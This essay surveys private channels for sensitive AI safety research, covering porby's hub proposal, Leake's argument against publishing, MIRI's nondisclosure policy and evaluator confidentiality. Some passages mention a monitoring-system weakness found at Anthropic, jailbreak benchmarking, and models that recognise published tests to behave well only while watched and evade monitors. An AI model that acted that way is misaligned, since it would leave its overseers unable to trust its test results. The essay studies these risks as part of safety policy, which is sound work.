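# Private channels for sharing sensitive AI safety research

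## What makes safety research sensitive, and how it circulates now

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers publish much of it openly, in papers, company reports and forum posts. Some results are awkward to publish because strangers could use them to do damage or because they rely on information shared in confidence. A private channel is any arrangement for sharing such results with chosen people under agreed rules. It can be as simple as an email between two friends who promise to keep the contents private. More formal channels add labels that set out who may see what, checks on people before they get access, contracts, and protection for the files.

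Much of the difficulty comes from the overlap between alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their makers and users intend, and capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a September 2022 forum post by a researcher who writes under the name porby, illustrates the overlap with an invented case and proposes a shared private space. In the case, an independent researcher studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data accidentally finds a trick that makes models learn general patterns much faster. The trick does well on tests of whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. It also lets a small model, trained on a single workstation, predict text better than text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's commercial models of the time. The researcher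 would like to tell somebody, in case the trick helps other safety work, but has no close working relationships in the field, and the wrong listener could use the trick to speed up AI development generally. Porby called the premise exaggerated and expected real cases of this kind to be much milder.

### Infohazards and exfohazards

Safety researchers call information of this sort an "infohazard", short for information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2011 paper. His definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, covers any risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information can therefore be an infohazard even if no harm follows, and it can still be worth sharing if the likely benefit outweighs the risk.

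People use "infohazard" in two ways, as the AI safety company Conjecture noted in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Some mean information that harms the person who hears it, and others mean information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that the word should keep only the personal meaning, as with a spoiler for a half-read book. He settled on "exfohazard", adapted from a commenter's suggestion, for information such as a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing this would not hurt the average person, who could sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. Another commenter defended the broad use of "infohazard" because people in biodefence already use it that way. The two words are compatible. An infohazard is any true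 information that could cause harm if it spreads, and an exfohazard is information that harms other people when it gets out.

Someone who would rather not hear a spoiler has no reason to look for it, but someone who holds an exfohazard may profit from using or selling it. A private channel therefore has to give its members some reason to keep quiet.

Bostrom also distinguished three ways in which information can be dangerous, and they affect how much a researcher has to hide. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea alone can be enough for a capable reader to work out the details. Drawing attention to something already published can help an attacker who has many options and doesn't know which is promising. Conjecture's list of presumed infohazards covers all three, from code that trains neural networks faster, to techniques and theories, to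 the mere fact that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique to speed up training.

Even the broad sense of "infohazard" doesn't cover everything safety researchers withhold. An evaluator who learns a company's release schedule in confidence can't publish it, even if publishing it would endanger nobody. The wider term "sensitive finding" covers any safety result whose open publication might do harm or break a confidence.

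### Kinds of sensitive finding

The trick in porby's story speeds up capabilities, and there is a milder example in interpretability research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, often with safety in mind. In December 2022 a team released H3, a language-model design that does without attention, the step in which a model compares every part of a text with every other part. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, n, while H3's grows as n log n, so H3 can handle longer texts. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recounts that the H3 team wrote that they were inspired by interpretability work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

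People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter there replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this sort had reached the leading models. But they warned against taking comfort from that, because so few capability advances last that each case gives little information, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* names two techniques that did spread. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models behave as intended. The other is the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped lead to later reasoning models.

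People who worry about a leak of such a result expect it to harm everyone rather than a particular victim, because faster progress leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. The damage would last roughly as long as other developers would have needed to find the result themselves, which nobody can know in advance. Companies have a more immediate reason for silence. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* cited scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people struggle to check. The commenter said it makes up much of the safety research at large companies, which probably don't want to publish it by default because it is also useful for capabilities.

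Weaknesses in a model's safeguards cause harm sooner, and to people who could in principle be identified. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven known jailbreak techniques on eight models, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They published an overall grade for each model but withheld the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code. A criminal with those materials could use a model to harm people until the weakness was fixed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it. Computer security has a norm of announcing a flaw only after a fix is in place, which the incubator Nonlinear included in its summaries of writing on infohazards. However, all eight models in the benchmark were open-weight, meaning that anyone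 can download and run them. Developers can't patch the copies already in circulation, so an attack that works on those copies will keep working.

Findings about dangerous capabilities concern what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. Opinions differ on how much of this can be public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a qualified independent party can examine the material, in response to the view that the most important safety evaluations can't be released because release would create the risk they measure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general lessons widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also thought a risk model's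 structure was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply less well in other settings.

Maple and colleagues expect only ever to publish results on indiscriminate weapons pooled across all the models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and most attackers are held back by a lack of specialist knowledge. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each named model once they can attach margins of error, because child-safety experts told them this would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. A leak about weapons could hurt the general public, and how long the danger lasts depends on what leaked. A recipe stays useful to an attacker until defences are in place, whereas a report that a particular model gives good advice presumably matters less once its maker fixes or withdraws it.

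Outside evaluators also hold company secrets, and a leak could harm the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Evaluators who work inside a company's offices learn even more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as research plans and details of how a company develops its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. Evaluators may pick up both by accident from overheard conversations. Even denying access to a model can reveal information, so METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)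 warns staff against it, since a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access.

A rival gains from such a leak at once, and the evaluator loses too, because companies will be slower to grant access again. Know-how stays with an evaluator who changes jobs, whereas a launch date stops being secret on launch day. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, citing the one-year US restriction on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work from banks they have supervised. A company secret can also be a safety problem. During three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, a METR employee found that changing one setting caused the company's monitoring system to misclassify the traffic of its own AI agents, which made it much less likely that anyone would review that traffic. METR reported this weakness publicly, even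 though it was also a proprietary detail.

Test material differs from other sensitive material because it can be harmless in itself and still lose its value when published. Developers can train a model on published questions, which raises its score without improving its behaviour. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, therefore splits the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety test between a public practice set and a private official one. A leak permanently spoils the questions involved, so testers must write new ones, and it also harms anyone who relied on the scores. Some safety researchers would extend the same caution to descriptions of monitoring tools. A commenter on porby's post feared that a future AI system trained on the whole internet would learn from those descriptions how to defeat the tools. Porby agreed that keeping such material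 out of easily scraped data was easy and worth doing, but would not have made a channel much harder to use for that purpose.

### How findings travel now

Some knowledge in the field is never written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which drew on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, began from the observation that many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and coworking spaces. The interviews covered broad views of AI risk, not secret results, so they are indirect evidence about sensitive findings. They do suggest that access to unwritten ideas depends heavily on working in the places where people discuss them.

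Researchers usually share written material privately through a shared document. In 2022 porby knew of no dedicated system for private alignment research, and neither did the people porby asked. Informal social networks met some of the need, for instance by passing Google Docs around, but porby thought they would be hard to expand safely. A recipient can copy the text or describe it to a friend, and the writer has no record of who knows what. A document also reaches only people whom the writer or the writer's friends already know, so it misses strangers who have solved the same problem or could point out that someone else tried it last year.

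Direct messages and email get around this a little, because anyone can write to a stranger. When a newcomer asked porby for advice, porby answered that people in the field will often reply to polite messages that don't ask for too much, and that mentoring programmes and grants can help build working relationships. Porby had less advice about material that might be dangerous. Advising on it takes both technical knowledge and a particular kind of trustworthiness. Few people who have both are free to answer frequent questions, and a newcomer can't easily tell who they are.

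Group chats make it easier to talk but harder to know who is reading. The same newcomer was keeping a running log of ideas in a Slack channel for mentors to read, and did not know whom to admit because some of the ideas were potentially harmful. Conjecture's policy treated public channels on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, as no more private than a forum post. It asked staff not to discuss private projects on any messaging platform except in small, protected groups with a clear membership. A chat also depends on one platform, so it excludes people whose employers forbid that service, and anyone who can break into the host's systems may be able to read the messages.

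Closed meetings let the organiser choose the audience. In a discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter recommended invitation-only workshops to encourage good research with less risk than open publication. A meeting leaves fewer copies than a document, but it favours people who can travel and are known to the organiser. Some gatherings with a guest list are still treated as public. Conjecture, for example, classed anything its staff discussed at EA Global, the effective altruism conference series, as public.

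All of these routes depend on personal acquaintance, which in turn depends on reputation. Conjecture wrote in 2022 that trust between organisations relied mostly on the threat that "if you leak agreed-upon secrets your reputation is forever tarnished", which seemed to be enough because the field was small. That threat is strong against someone with a career in the field, but it does little to restrain a person who is about to leave, and a newcomer with no reputation has nothing to offer as security.

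Contracts allow people who have never met to share sensitive research, and courts can enforce them. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids the signer to pass on specified information. Outside evaluators already work under such agreements, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Conjecture asked its own employees and interns to sign one. But an NDA is usually between one person or organisation and one company. An evaluator who finds a flaw under an agreement with one developer may be unable to warn another that has the same flaw, and the agreement can give the developer a say over what the public learns. Employees can talk to colleagues but often to nobody else. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, outsiders must guess what the companies are doing and may spend months repeating it. Some companies have programmes for accepting reports from outsiders, but these only bring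 findings into the company.

None of these arrangements covers the independent researcher in porby's story, who has no friends in the field and no employer. Nobody has counted how many people are in that position. Porby's replies to the newcomer are a small piece of direct evidence of what some of them do. The first strategy porby offered was not to work on questionable material that isn't widely known, and porby had already dropped a few lines of research for that reason.

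## Whether to withhold findings at all

Tamsin Leake (2024), co-founder and head of research at the research group Orthogonal, went much further than porby in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, posted on LessWrong on 2 May 2024. Leake asked the whole field to keep nearly everything it learns about AI to private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. If Leake is right, researchers need a closed counterpart to their whole literature, with room for everyone who now publishes, but if they should withhold only an occasional result, a small service that few people ever use would be enough.

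### The case for not publishing

Leake's argument rests on four claims:

- Research that helps only alignment is very rare, and it is hard to know beforehand whether a result will make things better or worse.
- Building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that pursues the right goals is much harder than building one with any goals at all.
- Many more people work on the easier problem, and they have far more resources.
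- Alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do. Succeeding quickly is no use if the other side gets there first.

Leake concluded that researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and that it almost never does. Leake also speculated that people drawn to alignment may reason better and so already have more of the ideas they need, which would make a published idea more useful to everyone else. Withholding results would slow alignment too, but Leake thought this worthwhile because alignment requires more sequential work than capabilities research does.

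Leake also answered some likely objections. One is that an idea is already public. Leake replied that an idea can be more or less public, and a post can draw attention to a technique that most engineers have overlooked. If a ship has 85% sailed, Leake wrote, there is no reason to help it to 87%. Another objection is that a single researcher's work will hardly matter, to which Leake replied that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction.

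Leake's post recommended private communication between trusted researchers, but said that "there is currently no infrastructure for this", although porby had proposed such infrastructure twenty months earlier. Leake suggested that researchers keep their ideas to themselves, and that anyone who found this too difficult should stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. In practice, this meant that people without trusted colleagues were advised to tell nobody.

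Leake took a milder line in the replies, explaining that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, because many published by default or overestimated the benefit. Leake also listed some work that was usually fine to publish, mainly research on what goals to give an AI rather than how to make it adopt them. One commenter objected that the theory of agents, which Leake had included, would also contribute to capabilities.

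### Does publication help the wrong side more?

Leake's claim that the two kinds of research overlap has good support. *Alignment and capabilities: what's the difference?* gives the example of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. A team at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to make AI safer, and in their paper it also made image classification more accurate. The post's other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system that does what its user wants is usually a better product, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

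However, overlap alone doesn't show that publication helps capabilities more than safety. A commenter named Ryan gave a rough example in which more than ten people work on capabilities for each person working on safety, and the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by less than 10%. Ryan compared this with a case where they all stop publishing and safety research slows by 50%.

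Ryan's reasoning can be turned into a general rule. Suppose withholding findings would slow safety research by a fraction *s*, and published safety work supplies a fraction *f* of capabilities progress. Withholding findings would then reduce safety research to 1 − *s* of its former pace and capabilities research to 1 − *f*, so it would improve safety's relative position only if *f* is larger than *s*. If it halved the pace of safety research, safety papers would have to account for more than half of all capabilities progress to justify withholding them. If it slowed safety research by only 5%, they would have to account for just over 5%, which is much easier to believe.

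Leake used the difference in numbers as a reason for silence, but it also counts partly against silence, because a small group's papers are unlikely to supply a large share of a much bigger group's progress. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gave an older and very rough count of 100,000 machine-learning researchers working on capabilities and 300 on alignment. At that ratio, alignment papers would supply half of the progress in capabilities only if each alignment researcher contributed as much to it as about 300 capabilities researchers.

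Leake replied that averages can mislead, giving the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which let OpenAI turn "weird text predictors into a very generally useful product", a large effect for one technique. Ryan doubted the example but agreed that safety researchers could speed things up a lot if they do produce advances far more useful than those of people aiming directly at capability and profit. A commenter called O O disagreed that the technique had helped at all, saying that it makes models worse at some tasks and that they play chess well without it. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a capability, since a technique can lower a model's score at chess and still bring in customers.

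Habryka, another commenter, thought the financial effect mattered most. Methods that make AI more helpful also make it more profitable, and profit attracts investment in more powerful systems, while developers don't pay for the risk of catastrophe they impose on everyone. This is a serious argument for Leake's side because it holds even if no rival engineer reads the paper. But it is a weak argument for a private channel, at least one that includes company staff, since they could use the unpublished method to improve their products.

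How much the field would lose by not publishing depends on how useful its published research is. *PSA* argues that almost nobody is working directly on how to align a superintelligence. If that is right, most of what the field publishes has little bearing on Leake's race, and losing it would matter less than Ryan supposed. One critic of Leake saw this as the main disagreement. In the critic's view, anyone who thought that existing alignment work achieved nothing, and was perhaps capabilities work in disguise, would have reason to want it stopped altogether and should argue for that openly. The critic also thought that very few capability insights, if any, had come from alignment work, but neither the critic nor Leake gave a count.

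### Ideas and tested results

The commenter leogao argued that ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that it is hard to convince anyone of them without a reputation for being right, because everyone is busy with their own plans. In leogao's view, researchers learn to ignore general ideas because there are too many of them. They don't know which ideas are correct, and finding out takes experiments or the backing of someone they respect.

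A commenter who agreed with leogao pointed to the history of deep learning. Some very successful methods, such as the widely used training algorithm Adam, arguably worked for different reasons than their inventors gave. Many clever ideas, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, turned out to be nearly useless. The commenter also thought that outsiders overrate their own ideas because they can't see how far companies' secret research has advanced, and that people too frightened to test an idea never find out that it doesn't work.

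If leogao is right, most of what Leake wanted researchers to withhold is nearly harmless, because an unproven idea in a forum post has little effect. This weakens the claim that each public idea does some harm, but not Leake's claim that results overlap. leogao did say that anyone who had found a better way to set up a network before training, or a simple trick that made training more efficient, and had confirmed it in small experiments, should think again before publishing. Porby's imaginary researcher was in this position, with benchmark results showing that the trick worked.

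These are the impressions of people with experience in the field, and nobody in the thread measured how often published ideas influence later work. The argument also applies only to ideas that are useful immediately. A change in how people think about a problem may take years to have any effect and leave no experiment to point to.

### Who counts as trusted, and what secrecy does to thinking

Leake's alternative to publication needs a group of trusted researchers, and one commenter doubted that anyone could define such a group in a principled, non-self-serving way. The commenter argued that the labels "alignment" and "capabilities" were not enough to define it. As examples, the commenter gave music generators, which are plainly capabilities work and bring money into AI but aren't built to end the world, and research that tries to build better models of primate vision. The commenter added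 that if indirectly helping AI is enough to condemn a project, Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should not have published either. Leake defended the distinction by saying that the trusted people were those who took care over the long-term effects of their actions.

The commenter's challenge doesn't refute any of Leake's four claims, since publication may do harm even if nobody can say whom to trust. But it affects the remedy, because people who withhold a result are judging their own work and their own friends. Their stake in both is a reason to have somebody else review the decision.

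The same commenter objected more broadly that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". Leogao agreed that fear of speaking harms the field, and that fear of even thinking about capabilities harms it more. Leogao also thought that understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to succeed is valuable for alignment. Others said that a newcomer with no public work has no way to become known as a researcher, and that universities, which had been important in persuading policymakers, would be harder to win over.

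Most of the thread's participants could accept a narrower version of Leake's position, that researchers should compare the likely benefits and harms of publishing beforehand and be most careful with tested methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train. On this view, a private channel is useful for only a small share of findings. One critic of the post recommended that small groups who trust each other share research internally first, consider the side effects, and then perhaps release it in stages.

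### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the alignment problem since about 2003, had already tried something close to what Leake wanted. In MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered projects begun in 2017, including a search for new foundations for AI that could replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's internal numbers that developers use to train almost all modern systems.

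MIRI's worry was about concepts, so leogao's point about tested results doesn't fully answer it. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, keeps track of errors but makes no computation faster, so publishing it can't speed anyone up. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. Soares could not tell which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and thought it could take a long time to see where an insight led, which called for delay, perhaps a very long one.

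Soares also gave reasons unrelated to danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time. Its early work was also too confused to be much use to them. Soares compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but could explain it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations that anyone trained in physics could use. Soares thought the field could wait until MIRI had its equivalent of those equations.

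The most unusual reason was that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas before they had worked out whether those ideas might help capabilities. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process, the same people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely, because they could decide later whether an idea was safe to release. The evidence is the researchers' own reports, including Soares's, and MIRI published no comparison of what the open and closed sessions produced.

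This is compatible with the complaint that secrecy harms thinking. MIRI's researchers felt freer because they could say anything to their colleagues at MIRI. Leake advised people without such colleagues to say nothing to anybody, which removes the benefit Soares described and keeps the fear. A private channel could give isolated researchers some of the freedom MIRI's researchers had, if its members can talk frankly to each other.

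MIRI may not always have managed that itself. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017, describes a period before the announcement when staff were not even supposed to ask each other about their projects, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. A critical reply from MIRI's side, in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, disputed the account, calling many of the writer's claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

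Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and to judge candidates, donors would see less of its work, and outside researchers could not build on its results or correct them. If a finding came out late, others would have less time to use it and might waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI still predicted a substantial net gain in speed.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he was most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. MIRI still kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default. It later put policy work and public communication ahead of research because it no longer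 expected the alignment field to progress fast enough (MIRI, 2024).

This outcome is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps or harms research. MIRI was one organisation working on an unusually hard problem, and there is no open version of the project to compare it with. Soares and his colleagues were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals that others had published. The research may still have gone faster, as MIRI predicted, even though it did not succeed.

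Secrecy made MIRI's failed research less useful to others. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some areas of research, what failed, or why. An outsider with a similar idea can't find out whether MIRI already ruled it out. Publishing failures seems less risky than publishing successes, although a failed alignment method could still be useful for capabilities. A private channel could carry reports of failures to the few people who might otherwise repeat the work.

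MIRI's caution also affected a later, much smaller project. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa 2023) describes a team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. A participant later explained that the team had hesitated to share its ideas because an inexperienced team might have only a low chance of a big success, while sharing might carry a fixed chance, perhaps 15%, of a large boost to capabilities whether or not the project worked. The project could then do more harm than good on average.

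The participant called every number very rough, and such decisions are hard because they depend on these numbers. If the chance of success is 10%, a success has to be worth more than 1.5 times the harm of the boost to justify a 15% risk. If the chance is 1%, a success has to be worth more than 15 times the harm. The participant admitted that it is difficult to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for a project like this. The participant came to want less privacy as the work went on, because the team had developed research directions that outsiders could give feedback on.

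Under both MIRI's policy and Leake's advice, researchers withhold findings unless they have a reason to share them. Conjecture's 2022 policy instead assigns projects different levels of secrecy.

### When the reader is an AI

A separate argument for withholding safety research is that future models may learn from it how to defeat the tools that monitor them, even if no human reader ever misuses it. A commenter warned porby of this in 2022 and wanted a library that was encrypted, on paper, or on offline computers, so that researchers would not post their "battle plans" where an AI could read them.

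Porby thought such a library would help only in narrow circumstances. The AI would need to be able to use the research against people and to obtain it by hacking or deception if it weren't public, yet not be extremely dangerous without it. The commenter replied that even a small improvement in humanity's chances was worth having. Keeping a secret out of training data is also much easier than removing a published document, because copies and discussions of the document will survive elsewhere.

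Porby was considering a very powerful adversary, but a much weaker model could benefit too. A model that recognises a published test can behave well during the test and differently afterwards, even if it could not have hacked its way to the test's description. The argument is therefore stronger for specific material, such as exact test scenarios and the weaknesses of particular monitors, than for general theory. Leake's argument covers a different set of findings, since a test for deception may be useless to anyone trying to make models more powerful.

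In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies worked on ways to keep selected material out of training data. Developers can use an automatic filter to remove documents on a chosen subject, such as biological weapons, before training. Authors can also add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find and exclude any document containing it. Either method could be used for safety research. However, a filter can miss a paraphrase, and a canary string works only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the text keeps it. Neither method stops a model with web access from reading the page while doing a task.

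Removing safety research from a model's training data will also make the model less helpful for safety work, which researchers increasingly use AI models for. A developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but would then have to control which model is used for which job.

Keeping material away from AI systems doesn't require keeping it secret from people. A site that requires a login and blocks automated copying will keep out most programs that collect training data, even if thousands of people have accounts. Such a site would do almost nothing to address Leake's concern, which was about human readers.

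### What would settle the dispute

The main things to measure are how much published safety research advances capabilities and how much withholding it would slow safety progress. Nobody has good figures for either. To estimate the first, researchers could list the techniques behind the leading models, trace where each came from, and ask how soon someone would have found it anyway. This is difficult even for interpretability, one of the best-known cases. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* was not sure that intuitions from interpretability had helped much with capabilities, and thought such a diffuse influence very hard to trace. Companies know which techniques they use but often keep them secret.

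Work on the problem could also start small, with the disagreement between Leake and the critics. People who know of safety results that helped capabilities may not want to draw attention to them by naming them. One critic suggested giving the examples to a trusted third party, who could confirm that they exist without sharing the details. A handful of confirmed cases would be strong evidence against the view that there are almost none.

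Leogao's claim that untested ideas are worth little is easier to check. Researchers could collect old safety papers and forum posts, written before anyone knew which would matter, and ask experienced engineers to choose the ones worth building on. If the engineers chose no better than chance, that would support publishing untested ideas openly. If they reliably picked the ones that later proved useful, Leake's fears would look more reasonable.

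Releasing research that was withheld years ago could provide evidence about the downsides of secrecy. If MIRI released the full record of the projects it began in 2017, readers could judge whether anything in it would have advanced AI capabilities, how much of it others had since rediscovered, and whether open criticism might have exposed the projects' problems sooner. One organisation's record would not settle the question, but it would be better evidence than recollections.

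The argument that models could learn to recognise tests and evade monitors from published research in their training data can be tested more directly than the others. Developers could train two otherwise identical models, one with this research and one without, and compare how often each does so. They would need to repeat the experiment as models improved, and to let both models search the web in some trials, because removing the research from training data may make little difference to a model that can find it online.

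## Proposals for a shared private research space, and why they stalled

Even if only a small share of findings need a private channel, somebody has to build it, decide who gets in, and respond to the people who use it. Porby proposed a shared one in September 2022, in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. Roman Leventov proposed a simpler version in January 2023, and Albert (2025) proposed a much more elaborate one in *Ethics Nexus*. None of the three seems to have opened. Porby's proposal is the most useful to study because porby asked people in the field what they thought of it and reported their answers.

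### What porby wanted to build

Porby started from three invented cases. In one, the independent researcher with the training trick has a result and nobody to give it to. In another, an independent researcher wants to start an alignment project on a topic that touches on capabilities. The capabilities part is already published, but in an obscure subfield, and the researcher suspects that most people building AI systems haven't seen it. Asking about it on a public forum could draw their attention to it, but without asking, the researcher can't find out whether somebody has already done the work or get comments on the plan.

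In the remaining case, an employee works at an imaginary technology giant where colleagues have accidentally found something with interesting implications for alignment. The company doesn't want to pursue the result because it won't make models more capable. It also doesn't want to publish the result, partly because doing so could hint at future products. The employee finds some support in the department but also some resistance, and gives up.

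The two independents can decide for themselves what to share, but the employee needs the company's permission, so even a good private channel would help the employee less. Porby thought large organisations would want a strong legal guarantee that readers would keep their information private, so Porby wanted contracts as well as technical protection.

The design was a central hub, independent of any one organisation, for work that isn't obviously safe to make public. Anyone, with or without an employer in the field, could submit anything from a question to a finished paper with its data and code. Reading any submission would require explicit approval, which would be harder to get for more sensitive material, and only a handful of people could read the most sensitive items. Each submission could have its own minimum access level.

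Permissions would have to depend on a reader's employer as well as these levels, because a company might not want a rival's staff to read its material, however trustworthy they were. Porby also worried that companies doing capabilities research might treat anyone who had read the hub's contents as legally "tainted", which could keep their employees from joining. That made the wording of the contracts important.

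Porby described the matching of submissions only briefly, but the example of the researcher with the obscure topic shows what it would involve. The researcher sends in a short description and asks whether anybody is working on the topic. Because the researcher can't read the hub, somebody with access has to notice the question, compare it with what the hub already holds, and write back. The reply might be that the work already exists, that the plan has a flaw, or that the topic is better left alone. If another member is doing similar work, the guide could ask for that member's consent and then introduce the two.

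A guide would have to word these replies carefully, a problem porby did not discuss. Telling someone that their idea is already taken reveals that somebody thought it worth pursuing, and a person who sent in enough questions could work out roughly what the hub contained. Porby did expect some awkwardness in the private forum that would go with the hub, where people in the same conversation might have permission to see different things. Porby also expected it to be quieter than the public Alignment Forum.

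Some people with access would therefore have to watch for new submissions and offer guidance. Porby hoped this would be manageable, since the field was tiny and little of its work would need the hub. If the field grew a lot, guidance might become a bottleneck, which porby called a good problem to have.

### Why porby thought modest security was enough

Porby intended the hub for alignment research that overlapped with capabilities a little more than was ideal for publishing, not as a "repository of doom" for the field's most dangerous secrets. That called for basic measures, such as never storing anything unencrypted, and enough care to make a business customer comfortable. Porby thought the designers could probably ignore threats like the kidnapping of a member, because anyone who wanted this sort of knowledge could more easily hire a senior person from a company that works on capabilities.

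This reasoning depends on the contents being only mildly sensitive, which the hub could not guarantee. Submitting was supposed to be easy, and people would often submit a result because they didn't know how dangerous it was. Porby conceded that the researcher with the training trick might need to be extra careful. A collection of mildly sensitive results is also worth more to a thief than any one of them. The point about hiring is stronger. If a rival can buy the knowledge by offering a member a job, the choice of members and the terms of their contracts matter more than better encryption.

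Porby also considered whether the hub would encourage more research that touches on capabilities. It probably would, but porby expected the extra work to come mainly from people who had avoided such research because they worried about publishing it. If they published only in a place that kept secrets well, the risk would be much lower. Porby also saw a possible benefit, because fear of the wrong audience may steer researchers away from important questions. For example, a proof that a type of model needs a certain amount of computation could help alignment researchers while also showing which designs are more powerful in theory. The argument fails if the hub leaks, because the hub would then have encouraged research that people would otherwise have left alone.

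### What people in the field told porby

Porby contacted a dozen people about the idea, by porby's later count, and summarised their general attitude as "this seems like it could be useful, maybe, if it took off". But the hub didn't appear to solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was enthusiastic about helping to coordinate it. Porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would only put things into the hub that they would publish openly.

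The poll was small and informal, and porby did not list the people or the questions. The respondents were probably not the people the hub was meant for, because anyone porby thought worth consulting about the field likely had contacts in it already, whereas two of the three invented cases are about people with none. The answers are therefore weak evidence about whether isolated researchers needed a hub, but better evidence about who would run it, because the coordinators would have had to come from the group porby was asking.

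Porby still thought there was "an important hole in coordination" but no longer thought this proposal filled it well, and encouraged others to look for a better design. In the replies, porby wondered about a simple registry of people willing to answer occasional questions. A commenter suggested building on GlobaLeaks, free software for receiving whistleblower reports. Porby thought the two uses were quite different but might share some components.

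### How much work coordination would take

Coordinators would have to come from the same few knowledgeable and trusted people who already had little time for newcomers' questions. Without volunteers, the hub would have to pay such people to coordinate instead of doing research, and porby doubted that this was a good use of their time.

This rough estimate of the workload for two services is only an illustration, and all its times are guesses. The larger service has 20 member organisations, Albert's target for the second year of Ethics Nexus. Each organisation sends in one submission a month and has five people who need checking before they can read anything. The smaller service is for 50 independent researchers, who each send in one submission a year.

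| Task | Time for each | Larger service: 240 submissions, 100 readers | Smaller service: 50 submissions, 50 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a submission and judge how sensitive it is | 2 hours | 480 hours | 100 hours |
| Get a second opinion on who may see it | 1 hour | 240 hours | 50 hours |
| Compare it with every earlier submission | half a minute per earlier submission | 239 hours | 10 hours |
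| Reply to the submitter | 1.5 hours | 360 hours | 75 hours |
| Introduce two members, for one submission in four | 4 hours | 240 hours | 50 hours |
| Check a new reader | 3 hours | 300 hours | 150 hours |
| **Total for the first year** | | **1,859 hours** | **435 hours** |

The larger service would need slightly more than one full-time person. Shared among a dozen volunteers, the same number porby asked, it would take each about three hours a week, and the smaller service would take each about 40 minutes. Those are modest amounts of time, so the hours can't be the whole reason nobody volunteered. Coordinating also means interruptions, a duty to keep secrets for years, and blame if something leaks.

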